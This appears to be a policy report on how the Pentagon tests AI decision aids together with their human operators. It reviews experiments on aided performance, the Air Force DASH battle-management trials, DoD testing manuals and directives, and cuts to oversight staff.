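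Participants were right about 84% of the time alone and about 90% with the aid, but they would have done better by copying it. The aid raised their sensitivity (d′) by 0.54. Their aided sensitivity was still 0.29 below what they would have achieved by leaving every decision to the better partner, 0.69 below the ideal for a yes-or-no aid, and 1.00 below the ideal for graded evidence.

A likely reason is that people adjust too little. After each answer from the aid, participants moved their cut-off in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. Bartlett and McCarley could not rule out another explanation, that each person gave way to the aid in a fixed share of disagreements, and that this share varied widely between people.

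In two of the three experiments, the aid also displayed a number showing how strong its evidence was. This should have raised the best performance participants could achieve with the aid, but those who saw the number did no better than those who saw only the color. *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, by the same researchers, also reported that changing the format of the cues did not alter how much people depended on the aid. Developers therefore can't assume that adding a confidence score to a display will improve joint performance.

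These participants were university volunteers with about 100 practice trials, and trained imagery analysts might use an aid better. But the pattern extends beyond colored dots. In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024), people deciding whether two faces matched also came closest to the least efficient of the strategies tested. In earlier experiments, Meyer and Kuchar found that people tend to give good aids too little weight and worthless ones too much.

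In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), 127 people used aids of different reliability on tasks of different difficulty. Their performance fell furthest short of the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. They did not increase their reliance enough as the aid improved, much like the invented operators whose reliance stayed the same when the AI improved from 90% to 95%. Militaries are most likely to want an accurate aid for a task that people find difficult, which is when the algorithm's own score is an especially poor predictor of how well people will perform with it.

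## What experiments have found about people working with AI

Bartlett and McCarley's volunteers did better with an aid than without it, but they would have done even better by copying its answers. Two large meta-analyses, which pool results from many experiments, found the same pattern on average across a wide range of tasks.

### Two pooled estimates

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, started with 5,126 papers and kept 74, all published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included an experiment only if it measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. These papers contained 106 experiments, many with several conditions, which yielded 370 comparisons, or effect sizes.

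The experiments measured performance differently, for example by accuracy, error or quality. To put the results on one scale, the researchers calculated Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.64 means the average person with an AI does better than about 74% of people without one.

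In October 2026 the same researchers published a second analysis, limited to generative AI. For Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, AI agents searched for papers, decided which to include and extracted the numbers. The agents repeat the process on a schedule, so the estimates will change as new papers appear. This table compares the two analyses, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses:

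| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Effect sizes | 370 | 1,955, from 420 papers |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Effect sizes behind the last comparison | 370 | 171, from 54 experiments |

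On average, people performed better with AI than without it, but the combination did not outperform the better of the two working alone. The agreement between the two analyses is more convincing because they share almost no studies.

The 2024 analysis is the better guide to tools similar to the invented vehicle aid, because the 2026 one excluded simple classifiers and rule-based decision aids. In the 2026 analysis, smaller experiments tended to find larger gains over people alone, so the 0.53 may be too high. The researchers checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage. A second AI model, from a different company, agreed with 83% of the decisions on which papers to include and found no wrong figures in the 30 papers it checked. When the researchers removed eight outlying experiments, the shortfall against the better partner shrank from −0.35 to −0.20.

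Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the 2026 analysis tested the AI alone. The others may show that people did better with AI, but they can't show whether people working with AI did better than the AI alone.

Comparing the team with the better partner is also slightly unfair to the team. Whichever partner scores higher in an experiment has probably had some luck, so its score tends to overstate its ability. This effect is largest when the two partners are close in ability.

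### When combinations did better

In the 2024 analysis, the result depended heavily on which partner was stronger alone. When people were stronger, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46. When the AI was stronger, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54, although people still did much better with the AI than without it (0.74). The 2026 analysis also found that people gained more from an AI that was stronger than they were.

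The invented vehicle aid scores 90% on its own, and its operators score 80% without it. Before any joint test, the best guess from these results is that operators using the aid would score between those two figures.

One experiment in the 2024 analysis shows how little the AI's own score can reveal. Participants from the same pool used the same interface for several tasks, and the AI was 73% accurate on each:

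| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

A criterion based on algorithm accuracy would have rated the two aids equally good. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

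The kind of task also mattered. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the combination fell short of the better partner by 0.27. When they created something, such as a text or an image, the combination beat the better partner by 0.19. The second figure rests on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Identifying a vehicle is a choice among options, while drafting a plan of attack is closer to creation. In the 2026 analysis, the AI was well ahead of people on decisions but about level with them on creative work, which may explain the difference.

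Dividing the work between people and AI may help more than having a person review the AI's complete answer. In 2024 the researchers found only three experiments in which people and AI handled separate parts of a task assigned in advance, too few to draw a conclusion. By 2026 they had more, and some division of labor was associated with better results against both baselines. However, they tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat the finding as a hypothesis for new experiments. The evidence on explanations from the AI is less consistent. They made no significant difference in 2024 but were associated with larger gains over people alone in 2026.

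People and AI together can also outperform either alone without anyone having to decide when to trust the AI. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 2,100 written medical cases with known answers. The researchers collected over 40,000 diagnoses from medical professionals and five AI models, then simulated groups of people, groups of models and mixed groups. On average, groups of models outperformed 85% of the human diagnosticians. Mixed groups did better than groups of only people or only models, and adding a single model to a group of people improved its results substantially. People and models tended to make different mistakes, so when the models failed, a person often knew the answer.

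The study only simulated its mixed groups, so over-reliance and under-reliance on the AI could not affect their results. A soldier who sees the AI's answer on a screen has to react to it, so the study is better evidence for a design in which the operator and the AI judge each case separately and software combines their answers. The study also used written descriptions instead of real patients, and the researchers leave open whether the result would carry over to a clinic.

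### What the averages can predict about one system

In both meta-analyses, the experiments' results differed by much more than chance would explain. The usual measure of this heterogeneity, I², is the share of the variation that comes from real differences between studies. For the comparison with the better partner, I² was 97.7% in the 2024 meta-analysis and 93.8% in the 2026 one. For the comparison with people alone, it was 93.8% and 92.9%.

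The 2024 analysis contains enough information for a rough estimate of how widely the results are spread, which I² does not show. The average effect of −0.23 has a standard error of about 0.08. With around 100 experiments of roughly equal weight, that implies a standard deviation between experiments of about 0.8, several times the size of the average. If the effects follow a bell curve, nearly four in ten combinations would outperform the better of the person or the AI working alone, even though the average combination does not. The same calculation suggests that about one combination in eight would do worse than people without AI.

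An average benefit across aids is therefore not enough for an official to approve a particular one. The averages are more useful for planning a test, because they give a plausible effect size and a reason to include the AI-alone baseline.

Hedges' g also has to be converted into percentage points to be useful to a commander. Suppose the unaided operators' scores in the invented vehicle example have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A g of 0.64 would then be a gain of 3.2 points. If the standard deviation were 10 points, the same g would be a gain of 6.4 points.

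The participants are another reason for caution. The 2024 analysis mixed doctors, students and crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. Crowdworkers benefited less from AI than other participants in the 2026 analysis, but the type of participant made no significant difference in the 2024 one. Trained crews could do better than these participants because they know the task and may be better at spotting the AI's mistakes, or worse because they may be tired, rushed or under fire. Nobody can adjust the civilian figures for these differences without knowing which effect is larger.

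### Experiments with military participants

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared the results of 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with those of 702 civilians from nine countries who were of similar age and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most trials they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

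Cadets changed their answers 6.5% of the time and civilians 11.6%. (The paper's summary tables give higher rates, 14% and 23%, but the ratio is similar.) Cadets switched 8.5% of the time when told the adviser had been through extensive testing and training, but 4.6% when told both were still under way. For civilians the two rates were almost the same.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, and they think military education may be the reason. But the cadets were also much better at identifying aircraft, which gave them good reason to keep their own answers. They got 77% of the practice trials right, while the civilians got 52%, about what guessing would produce.

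The experiment also had as many conditions with wrong advice as with right advice, so a participant who ignored all of it would have lost little. With an aid that is right 90% of the time, the same reluctance would hurt performance much more. Finally, the civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar. The study does not show why cadets and civilians differed, but the size of the difference is a reason not to use civilians' reliance rates to predict how soldiers will behave.

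In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) tested 36 active-duty personnel, rather than cadets, on a job they were trained to do. The participants searched sonar scans of the seabed for threats in a simulator modeled on the real equipment. The scans came from practice missions, and the researchers had inserted artificial targets. Each person worked four sessions over more than 24 hours without sleep. In three of the sessions, software circled possible targets, with hit and false-alarm rates like those of systems already in service.

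The circles did not improve detection, although the researchers had expected them to. Accuracy with the circles held steady as the operators grew tired, but their trust in the software fell and their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. In real missions, operators' confidence ratings help determine what the Navy sends to investigate an object.

This experiment is closer to an acceptance test than anything in the meta-analyses, but it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Each scan contained only five targets of the main type, so a single miss lowered an operator's hit rate by 20 percentage points. The scoring was also stricter in sessions with the software's circles, because an operator who marked a real target but rejected the circle around it got no credit.

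The experiment also can't show whether the software protects tired operators, because nobody searched without it late at night. The researchers withheld the software's own hit and false-alarm rates for security reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether the operators did better or worse than the software alone.

Other studies did not include people working without help. In *Robots in the moral loop*, 62 cadets spent three months on command exercises with either a robot adviser or a human adviser doing the same job. That design can show whether cadets do as well with a robot as with a person, but not whether they need an adviser at all.

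### The Air Force's battle-management experiments

The Air Force has come closer to comparing whole teams in its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In these two-week events in Las Vegas, companies and military programmers build software for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight.

The series began in April 2025. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes how battle managers first worked through a combat scenario with their existing tools, then faced similar scenarios with new software that recommended possible actions against a target. With the software, their average decision time fell to one-seventh. The software also generated three times as many valid solutions as the humans alone and made errors about as often as they did. The solution count and error rate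 describe the software's own output, so only the decision time describes people working with it.

The second event, in July 2025, was DASH 2, the weapon-choice experiment that compared human-only with human-machine teams. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports some results from Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team that leads the series. The algorithm generated ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while the operators generated three in about 16 minutes. But the algorithm's suggestions "weren't necessarily completely viable", he said. His example was software that recommends a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud.

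The eight seconds cover only the algorithm's part of the team's decision time. As Claude stressed, someone still had to check the suggestions. If checking each of the ten suggestions took one minute (an invented figure), the team would need a little over ten minutes and would lose most of the advantage over 16 minutes.

Other accounts of the same event give different figures. Claude's figures imply that the machine was 120 times faster and produced about three times as many options. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the series, put the gains at sixteen times faster and thirty times as many options in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). One of the battle managers recalled that the process took about 10 minutes without AI, not 16. The three may have been describing different steps or different tools, but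 an acceptance decision would need one definition of when timing starts and stops.

More options are not always an advantage. Two vendors' tools each generated over 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. No crew could review about 300 solutions per problem, so the outcome would depend on the few that the software ranked highest. The Air Force has published only a general figure for validity. According to the Pentagon's news article on the event, the software was about as accurate as people. One algorithm's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, and a single adjustment would have raised that to more than 90%. Both figures measure the algorithm's accuracy, and the higher one is a projection.

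The way the events ran also makes it hard to separate the effect of the software from the effect of practice. In the first event, battle managers did the unaided scenario before the aided ones, so they had more experience by the time they used the tools. Using different scenarios kept them from repeating their earlier answers, but the later scenarios might have been easier.

DefenseScoop observed that developers at the second event often sat beside the battle managers during 45-minute simulations and used their comments to improve the software. This is a sensible way to develop a tool, but a unit in the field would not have developers beside it and would not have helped design the software.

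In the third event, the planning experiment of September 2025, people took about 19 minutes and 48% of their courses of action were viable. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the machines took less than a minute and that 97% of the best tool's output was viable. This compares the best of several tools with typical human performance, and again leaves out the people using the tools. One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the AI's plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave the operators something to build on. The operators evidently did further work on the plans, but Henley does not report how many were viable once they had finished.

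The simulation could not fully represent weather, so organizers manually announced effects such as airfield closures. The 97% figure is therefore weak evidence that the tools had overcome the problem Claude had described with infrared weapons and cloud.

Later events have produced even fewer numbers. In May 2026 the Air Force linked tools for the three tasks into one sequence, with Space Force personnel taking part. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026), Captain Adam Sochia said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier, and could complete five or six with the tool. That is a joint result, but it comes from one officer's recollection, and the team had gained a week's experience. In *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (DefenseScoop, 2026), Ohlund described only early trends, chiefly in speed, while analysis was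 still under way.

Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes software that assessed both baseline runs and runs with the vendors' tools in real time during the July 2026 event. The Air Force therefore seems to have the data to compare them, but the release includes no performance figures.

Reports from regular use are no more specific. *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Paul Damchik, a senior adviser in Army intelligence, said in November 2026 that automated target recognition had "really earned its place". He said it had taken a heavy burden off analysts, but thought vendors kept overpromising on automated intelligence analysis. Target recognition is also the job of the invented vehicle aid. A lighter workload is a real benefit, but it doesn't show that analysts identify more targets correctly.

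## What current Pentagon testing rules ask for

The Pentagon already requires testers to evaluate operators and AI together. It does not require the operators to achieve any particular result, and it lets each program decide how to measure their performance.

Directives, instructions and manuals bind the military services and defense agencies, while guidebooks and frameworks only advise them. The binding documents also contain optional provisions, marked by "may" instead of "must", which testers can skip.

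### The testing manual for AI

The most specific binding text is *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It took effect on 9 December 2024, and the copy on the Pentagon's policy website shows no amendments. It adds to the general instruction on operational testing, which already calls for testing with typical military users.

The manual requires testers to evaluate how the AI model interacts with the human-machine team and the rest of the system. Each program's master test plan must also include a strategy for evaluating human-machine teaming. Testing the hypothetical vehicle aid only on stored images would therefore break the manual's rules too.

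The requirements for the model are much more specific than those for the team. The plan must include measures of the model such as accuracy, precision and recall, all three of which are defined in a glossary. The Department of Defense doesn't require the strategy to include any particular measure of the team, and the glossary doesn't define "human-machine team." The manual mentions required performance figures only for the model, which developers may retrain until it reaches them.

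The rules are also stricter about test data than about operators. Testers need an independent test set that the developers have never seen. It must represent operational conditions and include cases unlike those in the training data. Testers also have to define what makes a test adequate. The manual's two examples are how far the test set differs from the training set and how closely it matches the real environment. Neither concerns the number of operators or their experience. A program could follow this part of the manual with 10,000 carefully chosen images and three operators (again, invented figures).

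The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, so it would cover the hypothetical vehicle aid. It excludes reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), generative AI and "other advanced types of AI" until test procedures for them mature. Test plans must still account for hallucinations, a fault usually associated with generative AI.

Tools like those in the Air Force's planning experiments fall outside the manual if they rely on generative AI, although the general instruction still applies. Testers must therefore try them with typical military users, but no binding rule written for AI specifies what to find out about how those users work with the tools.

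The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can also approve exceptions to the manual for systems on the office's oversight list.

### Eight items and no pass mark

The manual lists eight things that testers must evaluate under the heading of human-machine integration:

| Item | What testers evaluate |
|---|---|
| Tasks | What the system, including the human, is supposed to do, how, and what might prevent it |
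| Usability | The user's experience, the interface and ease of use |
| Accuracy, response time and workload | How often the system does its assigned tasks correctly, how often it does unintended ones, how fast it responds and how much work it can handle |
| Predictability | How well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including outside its expected conditions |
| Confidence | Whether there is confidence between user and system, including whether users can interpret its decisions |
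| Unexpected behavior | Whether users recognize it and react so as to prevent unintended outcomes |
| Support | The instructions and resources that users receive |
| Teaming | Whether human-machine teaming is operationally effective and suitable |

None of the eight items sets a pass mark for joint performance or requires an unaided baseline. The last item comes closest, because testers would struggle to call teaming effective if operators identified vehicles no better with the aid than without it. But the manual includes no instruction to make that comparison. A program could cover every item for the invented aid with a usability survey, some interviews and an exercise in which operators did well, without finding out how well they would have done unaided.

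The list also covers reliance only partly. The item on unexpected behavior should catch some over-reliance, since operators who accept every answer will not notice when the AI goes wrong. Under-reliance, which seems to have held back clinicians in four of the seven datasets that Campagner and colleagues analyzed, gets less attention. Only the item on confidence addresses it directly, and operators who completely trusted a poor aid could satisfy that item, because it does not cover whether their confidence is warranted.

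"Accuracy" is ambiguous too. In the first item, the system includes the human. If it also does in the third, accuracy there means joint performance, or how often the operator and the AI together get the task right. But the glossary defines the accuracy of an AI-enabled system as the percentage of a dataset that the model classifies or predicts correctly, which is algorithm accuracy.

That difference could decide whether a system passes. Suppose the invented vehicle aid has to reach an "accuracy" of 85%. The AI alone is right 90% of the time, but operators using it are right 84% of the time. The developer could cite the glossary and report a pass, while a tester who counted the operator as part of the system would report a failure.

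The manual covers every AI-enabled system, so it could not sensibly set a single pass mark. The right figure for spotting vehicles would mean little for predicting engine faults, and it naturally belongs in each program's requirements. But the manual could still have required every program to set a threshold for joint performance and name the baseline. It already requires something similar for the model, since each plan must include the model's measures and tailor them to the mission.

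### Advice for earlier tests

The advisory documents give more attention to how people and AI work together. In April 2024 the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which oversees the Pentagon's adoption of AI, issued a framework for testing human-systems integration. Human-systems integration is the engineering discipline that fits equipment, procedures, training and staffing to the people who use them. The framework covers 13 concepts and three kinds of evidence, but programs are not required to follow it.

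Part of it reached a wider audience through the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook*, published in February 2025. The guidebook, which is for government teams that run developmental tests, has a section on the office's testing frameworks, with a table of recommended actions for different human-systems integration concepts.

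The guidebook starts from the premise that AI is hard to test thoroughly because its outputs can be unpredictable, small changes in the input can alter them, and developers change the system often. Testers therefore can't easily generalize from one test to the next version or to new conditions. The guidebook's main remedy is to involve testers early, while engineers are still changing the model and planners are still working out the concept of employment, which states how the system will be used, by whom, for which tasks and with what authority.

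It recommends testing human-machine teaming and calibrated trust (trust that matches the system's reliability) to avoid "costly rework". This would help with a problem Helmer and colleagues described, where tests with people tend to come when changes are already hard to make. For the invented vehicle aid, a small trial during development could reveal, while the display was still easy to redesign, that operators were rejecting most of the aid's correct answers.

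The Department of Defense presents the guidebook as the testing community's current consensus and expects to update it. Like the manual, it postpones some issues, leaving those emerging in generative AI testing to later releases.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) followed in September. It covers machines that act physically and largely without human control, and excludes "human decision aids that do not physically act". The invented vehicle aid is one of those, so its testers would have to use the February guidebook, which the September one does not replace.

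The September guidebook has a section on methods and measures for human-autonomy teams, but it lists as one of the main difficulties that the Pentagon's models and measures for such teams are "not yet comprehensive or mature". That is a reasonable objection to setting one score for a pilot who leads a group of robotic aircraft, since testers may not agree on what good teamwork looks like.

This objection is much weaker for an aid that helps people choose among known categories. Testers can count how many vehicles operators identify correctly with and without the aid, just as Bartlett and McCarley counted correct answers about colored dots. They may still lack good measures of trust or mental workload, but they don't need those to find out whether the aid improves identification.

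In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the Pentagon and the services revise their weapons testing policies to require, among other practices, continuing input from end users. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of the report's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. Requiring end-user input would bring operators into testing earlier, but a program could collect their opinions without measuring their performance.

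### Human judgment over the use of force

Weapons with autonomous functions also come under the Department of Defense's binding Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which requires weapon designs to allow "appropriate" human judgment over the use of force. It also covers semi-autonomous functions and remotely operated armed platforms.

According to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the directive also requires anyone who authorizes, directs or operates such a weapon to use appropriate care. They must follow the law of war, applicable treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement, which set out when forces may fire.

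The directive is less strict than many people have thought. A former official whose Pentagon office rewrote it argues in War on the Rocks that myths about the policy, such as the belief that a human must always be in the loop, have discouraged the military from using autonomy. The official recalls that many people inside the Pentagon believed the original 2012 version banned autonomous weapons altogether.

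The design standard concerns what operators are able to do. A weapon could give its operators enough time, clear information and a way to stop an attack, yet they might still accept most of its mistakes. In the invented example, operators who adopted 80% of the vehicle aid's wrong answers would have had the chance to use their judgment every time. A joint test could show how well they used that judgment, but the standard does not define "appropriate" by a result they must achieve.

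Many advisory tools may fall outside the directive because it governs functions in weapon systems. Software that labels vehicles on an analyst's screen could influence a strike without being part of any weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, discusses treating the whole kill chain (the steps from finding a target to striking it) as a weapon system. If the Pentagon adopted that approach, the directive could also cover the analyst's software.

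President Trump's order of 5 June 2026 to revise the directive also requires annual reviews from then on, according to CSIS. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending and argued for tightening the definitions instead of rewriting the whole policy. The 90-day deadline fell on 3 September, but no replacement seems to have appeared by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

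In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. Shorter testing would make good joint tests harder to arrange, since they depend on scarce operators and realistic exercises.

### The British equivalent

The United Kingdom's nearest counterpart is Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), *Dependable Artificial Intelligence*. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the ministry published five ethical principles for AI in 2022 and added JSP 936 in 2024 to set more detailed policy for all of defense.

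The Pentagon has five ethical principles for AI, but it spreads the detail over several documents. The American testing manual counts those principles as part of the evidence for whether a system is effective and suitable, and adds a list of human-machine items. Britain's JSP 936 is broader, since it is a general policy on responsible AI rather than a manual for one stage of testing.

### Who checks the test plans

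Staff can quickly check whether results meet a numerical pass mark, but judging whether a human-machine teaming strategy is adequate takes someone who understands both the mission and human-subject experiments. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation does part of that work for the largest programs, and it has lost much of its staff.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to drop any functions the law does not require and to reduce its staff. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports a cut from 126 civilian positions, 106 of them filled, to 30. The number had risen to 45 by September 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

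The office had 173 programs on its oversight list in 2025, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). That is nearly four for each of its 45 civilian positions. The ratio is rough, because the office also has military staff and some civilians do administrative work.

The office's action officers, who assess individual programs, told GAO they had taken on more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They thought the losses made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. A stoppage on a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months. GAO acknowledged that the reorganization had streamlined some processes, but judged that the cuts limited how widely and deeply the office could oversee testing.

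None of these findings is specifically about AI, and GAO did not examine how the office reviews human-machine teaming strategies. Still, a plan for the hypothetical vehicle aid might include a commitment to "assess operator trust" but no comparison of aided and unaided operators. A reviewer with too many programs and no background in human performance might miss this omission, which an experienced reviewer would probably notice.

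Some programs may avoid the office's oversight altogether. Action officers worried that the services could use the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for prototyping and rapid fielding, to avoid certain operational tests. In its letter to Congress, GAO asked whether the office needs an explicit requirement to oversee such programs.

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which produced the 2024 framework, has staffing problems of its own. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved it under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, so its chief no longer reports directly to the Deputy Secretary. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examined the office's work on Responsible AI, the Pentagon's program for making AI safe and trustworthy. The program aims partly to build trust in AI through testing and monitoring.

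*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office had filled only three of its 10 authorized Responsible AI positions by February 2026. The council that coordinates this work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an account of the audit on the blog Bot Mutiny. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Four parts of the department told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems that collaboration would have helped with.

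GAO also surveyed 10 parts of the department about one use of AI each. In four cases, respondents said that no requirements matched the Responsible AI principles, and in three they were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). These cases show that programs can proceed without turning official principles into requirements, although ten selected cases cannot represent the 378 uses of AI the department had reported by February 2026.

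According to GAO, the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for measuring how new AI affects missions. Joint-performance data would be well suited to this. GAO recommended that the Pentagon define the council's role and how often it meets, and that it address the staffing shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations.

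## Choosing the unit to be accepted

Because the Pentagon's testing manual leaves "accuracy" ambiguous, officials need to decide whose performance they are judging before they set a pass mark. They could judge the model, the operator using it, or a larger system that includes them. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, argue that evaluations often overemphasize the machine even when a human expert is in control and the AI only supports them. Szajnfarber (2024), an engineer at George Washington University, uses a broader unit of analysis, the "socio-technical system", which means people and equipment together. Officials who adopt that unit still have to decide how many people and how much equipment to include.

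### Five possible units

For the invented vehicle aid, the options are:

| Unit | What it contains | What a pass justifies | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The component that turns an image into a label | Building this version into equipment | How it runs on the fielded hardware, and everything operators do |
| AI-enabled equipment | The model with its camera feed, processor, alerts and display | Giving it to operators for a trial | Whether operators identify vehicles better with it |
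| One operator with the equipment | A trained person who gives the final answer | Use by similar operators working alone at a similar pace | Handovers, second checks and competing duties |
| Crew | Everyone who shares the task, with their equipment and procedures | Issuing it to units with the same staffing, for that task | Faults in what reaches the crew, and what others do with its answers |
| Whole chain from sensor to action | Sensors, data links, crew, commander and whoever acts | A claim about missions like those in the test | Other kinds of mission, and often which link caused a failure |

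A model that passes testing can still perform worse once it is part of the equipment. For example, developers may compress a model to run on a smaller processor, and the Department of Defense manual tells testers to consider how compression affects the model.

A crew can also perform very differently from its members. Suppose single operators using the invented aid mislabel 7% of vehicles. A second operator who checks the images without the aid might catch half of those errors, leaving 3.5%. If the second operator also sees the AI's label, the same mistakes may convince both operators, and the second might catch only one error in seven, leaving 6%. A test of single operators would give 7% in both cases.

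The whole chain is the unit closest to the mission, but testing it makes the aid's measured effect smaller. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the camera gets a usable image of 85% of vehicles and the operator's answer arrives in time for 95% of those. Operators who are right 93% of the time with the aid then give a correct and timely answer for about 75% of all vehicles. Without the aid they are right 80% of the time, which gives about 65%. The aid's gain shrinks from 13 points to 10.5, and testers would have to detect it in a small number of expensive exercises.

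A reasonable rule is to choose the smallest unit that includes everyone whose work the AI changes. When an analyst labels vehicles, the unit is one operator with the equipment if nobody checks the labels, but the crew if a second analyst has to confirm each one. Nobody knows for certain in advance whose work will change. For instance, an analyst who works twice as fast may overwhelm the officer who receives the reports. A small trial during development can reveal such effects before officials commit to a unit.

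The Pentagon's documents leave programs to choose the unit to be accepted. The Department of Defense guidebook for developmental testers calls for results at the level of the component, the subsystem, the full system and the mission. The department's manual separates the model, its interaction with other components, the human-machine team and the system as a whole. Neither list distinguishes one operator from a crew, so a program could test operators one at a time and report that it had tested the team.

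### The same AI in different arrangements

After officials choose a unit, the people and the AI inside it can still share the work in different ways. When a car drifts out of its lane, for example, the software can warn the driver or steer the car back itself. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, call this choice the human-AI architecture, meaning how people and AI divide the tasks and relate to each other.

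In one simulation, an uncrewed vehicle has to cross a minefield. A drone scans the road ahead, a person or an AI judges whether it is clear, and a person or an AI chooses the route. Changing only how the simulated person worked with the AI significantly changed the results, although the AI's technical performance stayed the same. Some combinations gave results outside the range between the person alone and the AI alone, so an official could not have used those two results as limits on joint performance.

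In an earlier version, Singh and Szajnfarber's *Understanding the Tradeoffs of Human-AI System Architecting* found that the AI alone took 75.6 minutes on average to get the vehicle across and hit at least one mine in 20% of runs. When a simulated person reviewed the AI's confidence and took over the doubtful roads, the average time rose to 101.8 minutes, but the vehicle hit no mines.

Their larger version, published in *A Decade of AI and Systems Engineering* (2026), an issue of the International Council on Systems Engineering's magazine, compared 21 architectures with 5,000 runs per environment. In one architecture, the AI judges each road, and the person redoes the judgment if the AI's confidence is too low. In another, both judge every road, and when they disagree, the AI's answer is used only if the AI is at least five percentage points more confident than the person.

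The person and the AI had the same accuracy ranges in every architecture, but terrain affected some architectures much more than others. The difference in average crossing time between the fastest and slowest terrain ranged from 232 minutes for the steadiest architecture to 954 minutes for the most variable. On larger maps, risk grew most in the architectures where the person judged every road or had to approve the AI's judgments. A joint result from one architecture in one place may therefore be a poor guide to another architecture, or to the same one somewhere else.

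Every person in these experiments was simulated, so the sizes of these effects would not carry over to real operators. The poor results on larger maps are partly due to the assumption that each decision makes the person slightly less accurate. The 2026 model also assumed that the person's and the AI's confidence always matched their accuracy, and that a person was always available to help. Singh's dissertation, *Why Architectures that Ignore Humans Fail to Satisfy Policy Objectives*, presents such simulations as a way to decide which architectures are worth testing with people.

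### What testers have to hold fixed

For a joint result to mean anything, testers have to fix and record at least seven conditions:

| Condition | How it can change the result |
|---|---|
| Model version | A new version can make different mistakes, or more convincing ones |
| Alert threshold | A lower cut-off finds more targets but gives operators more false alarms to reject |
| Display | Operators may see the AI's answer before or after they form their own |
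| Procedure | Rules may set a time limit, require a second check or restrict who can overrule the AI |
| Training hours | New users may not know which kinds of image the AI gets wrong |
| Operator population | Specialists may spot errors that occasional users miss |
| Concept of employment | The task, the setting, the pace and the operator's authority all affect how carefully people check |

Testers can fix a condition as a range instead of a single value. If units will give their operators between four and twelve hours of training on the invented aid, the test should include operators from both ends of that range, because testers would learn little about operators with four hours of training by testing only those with twelve.

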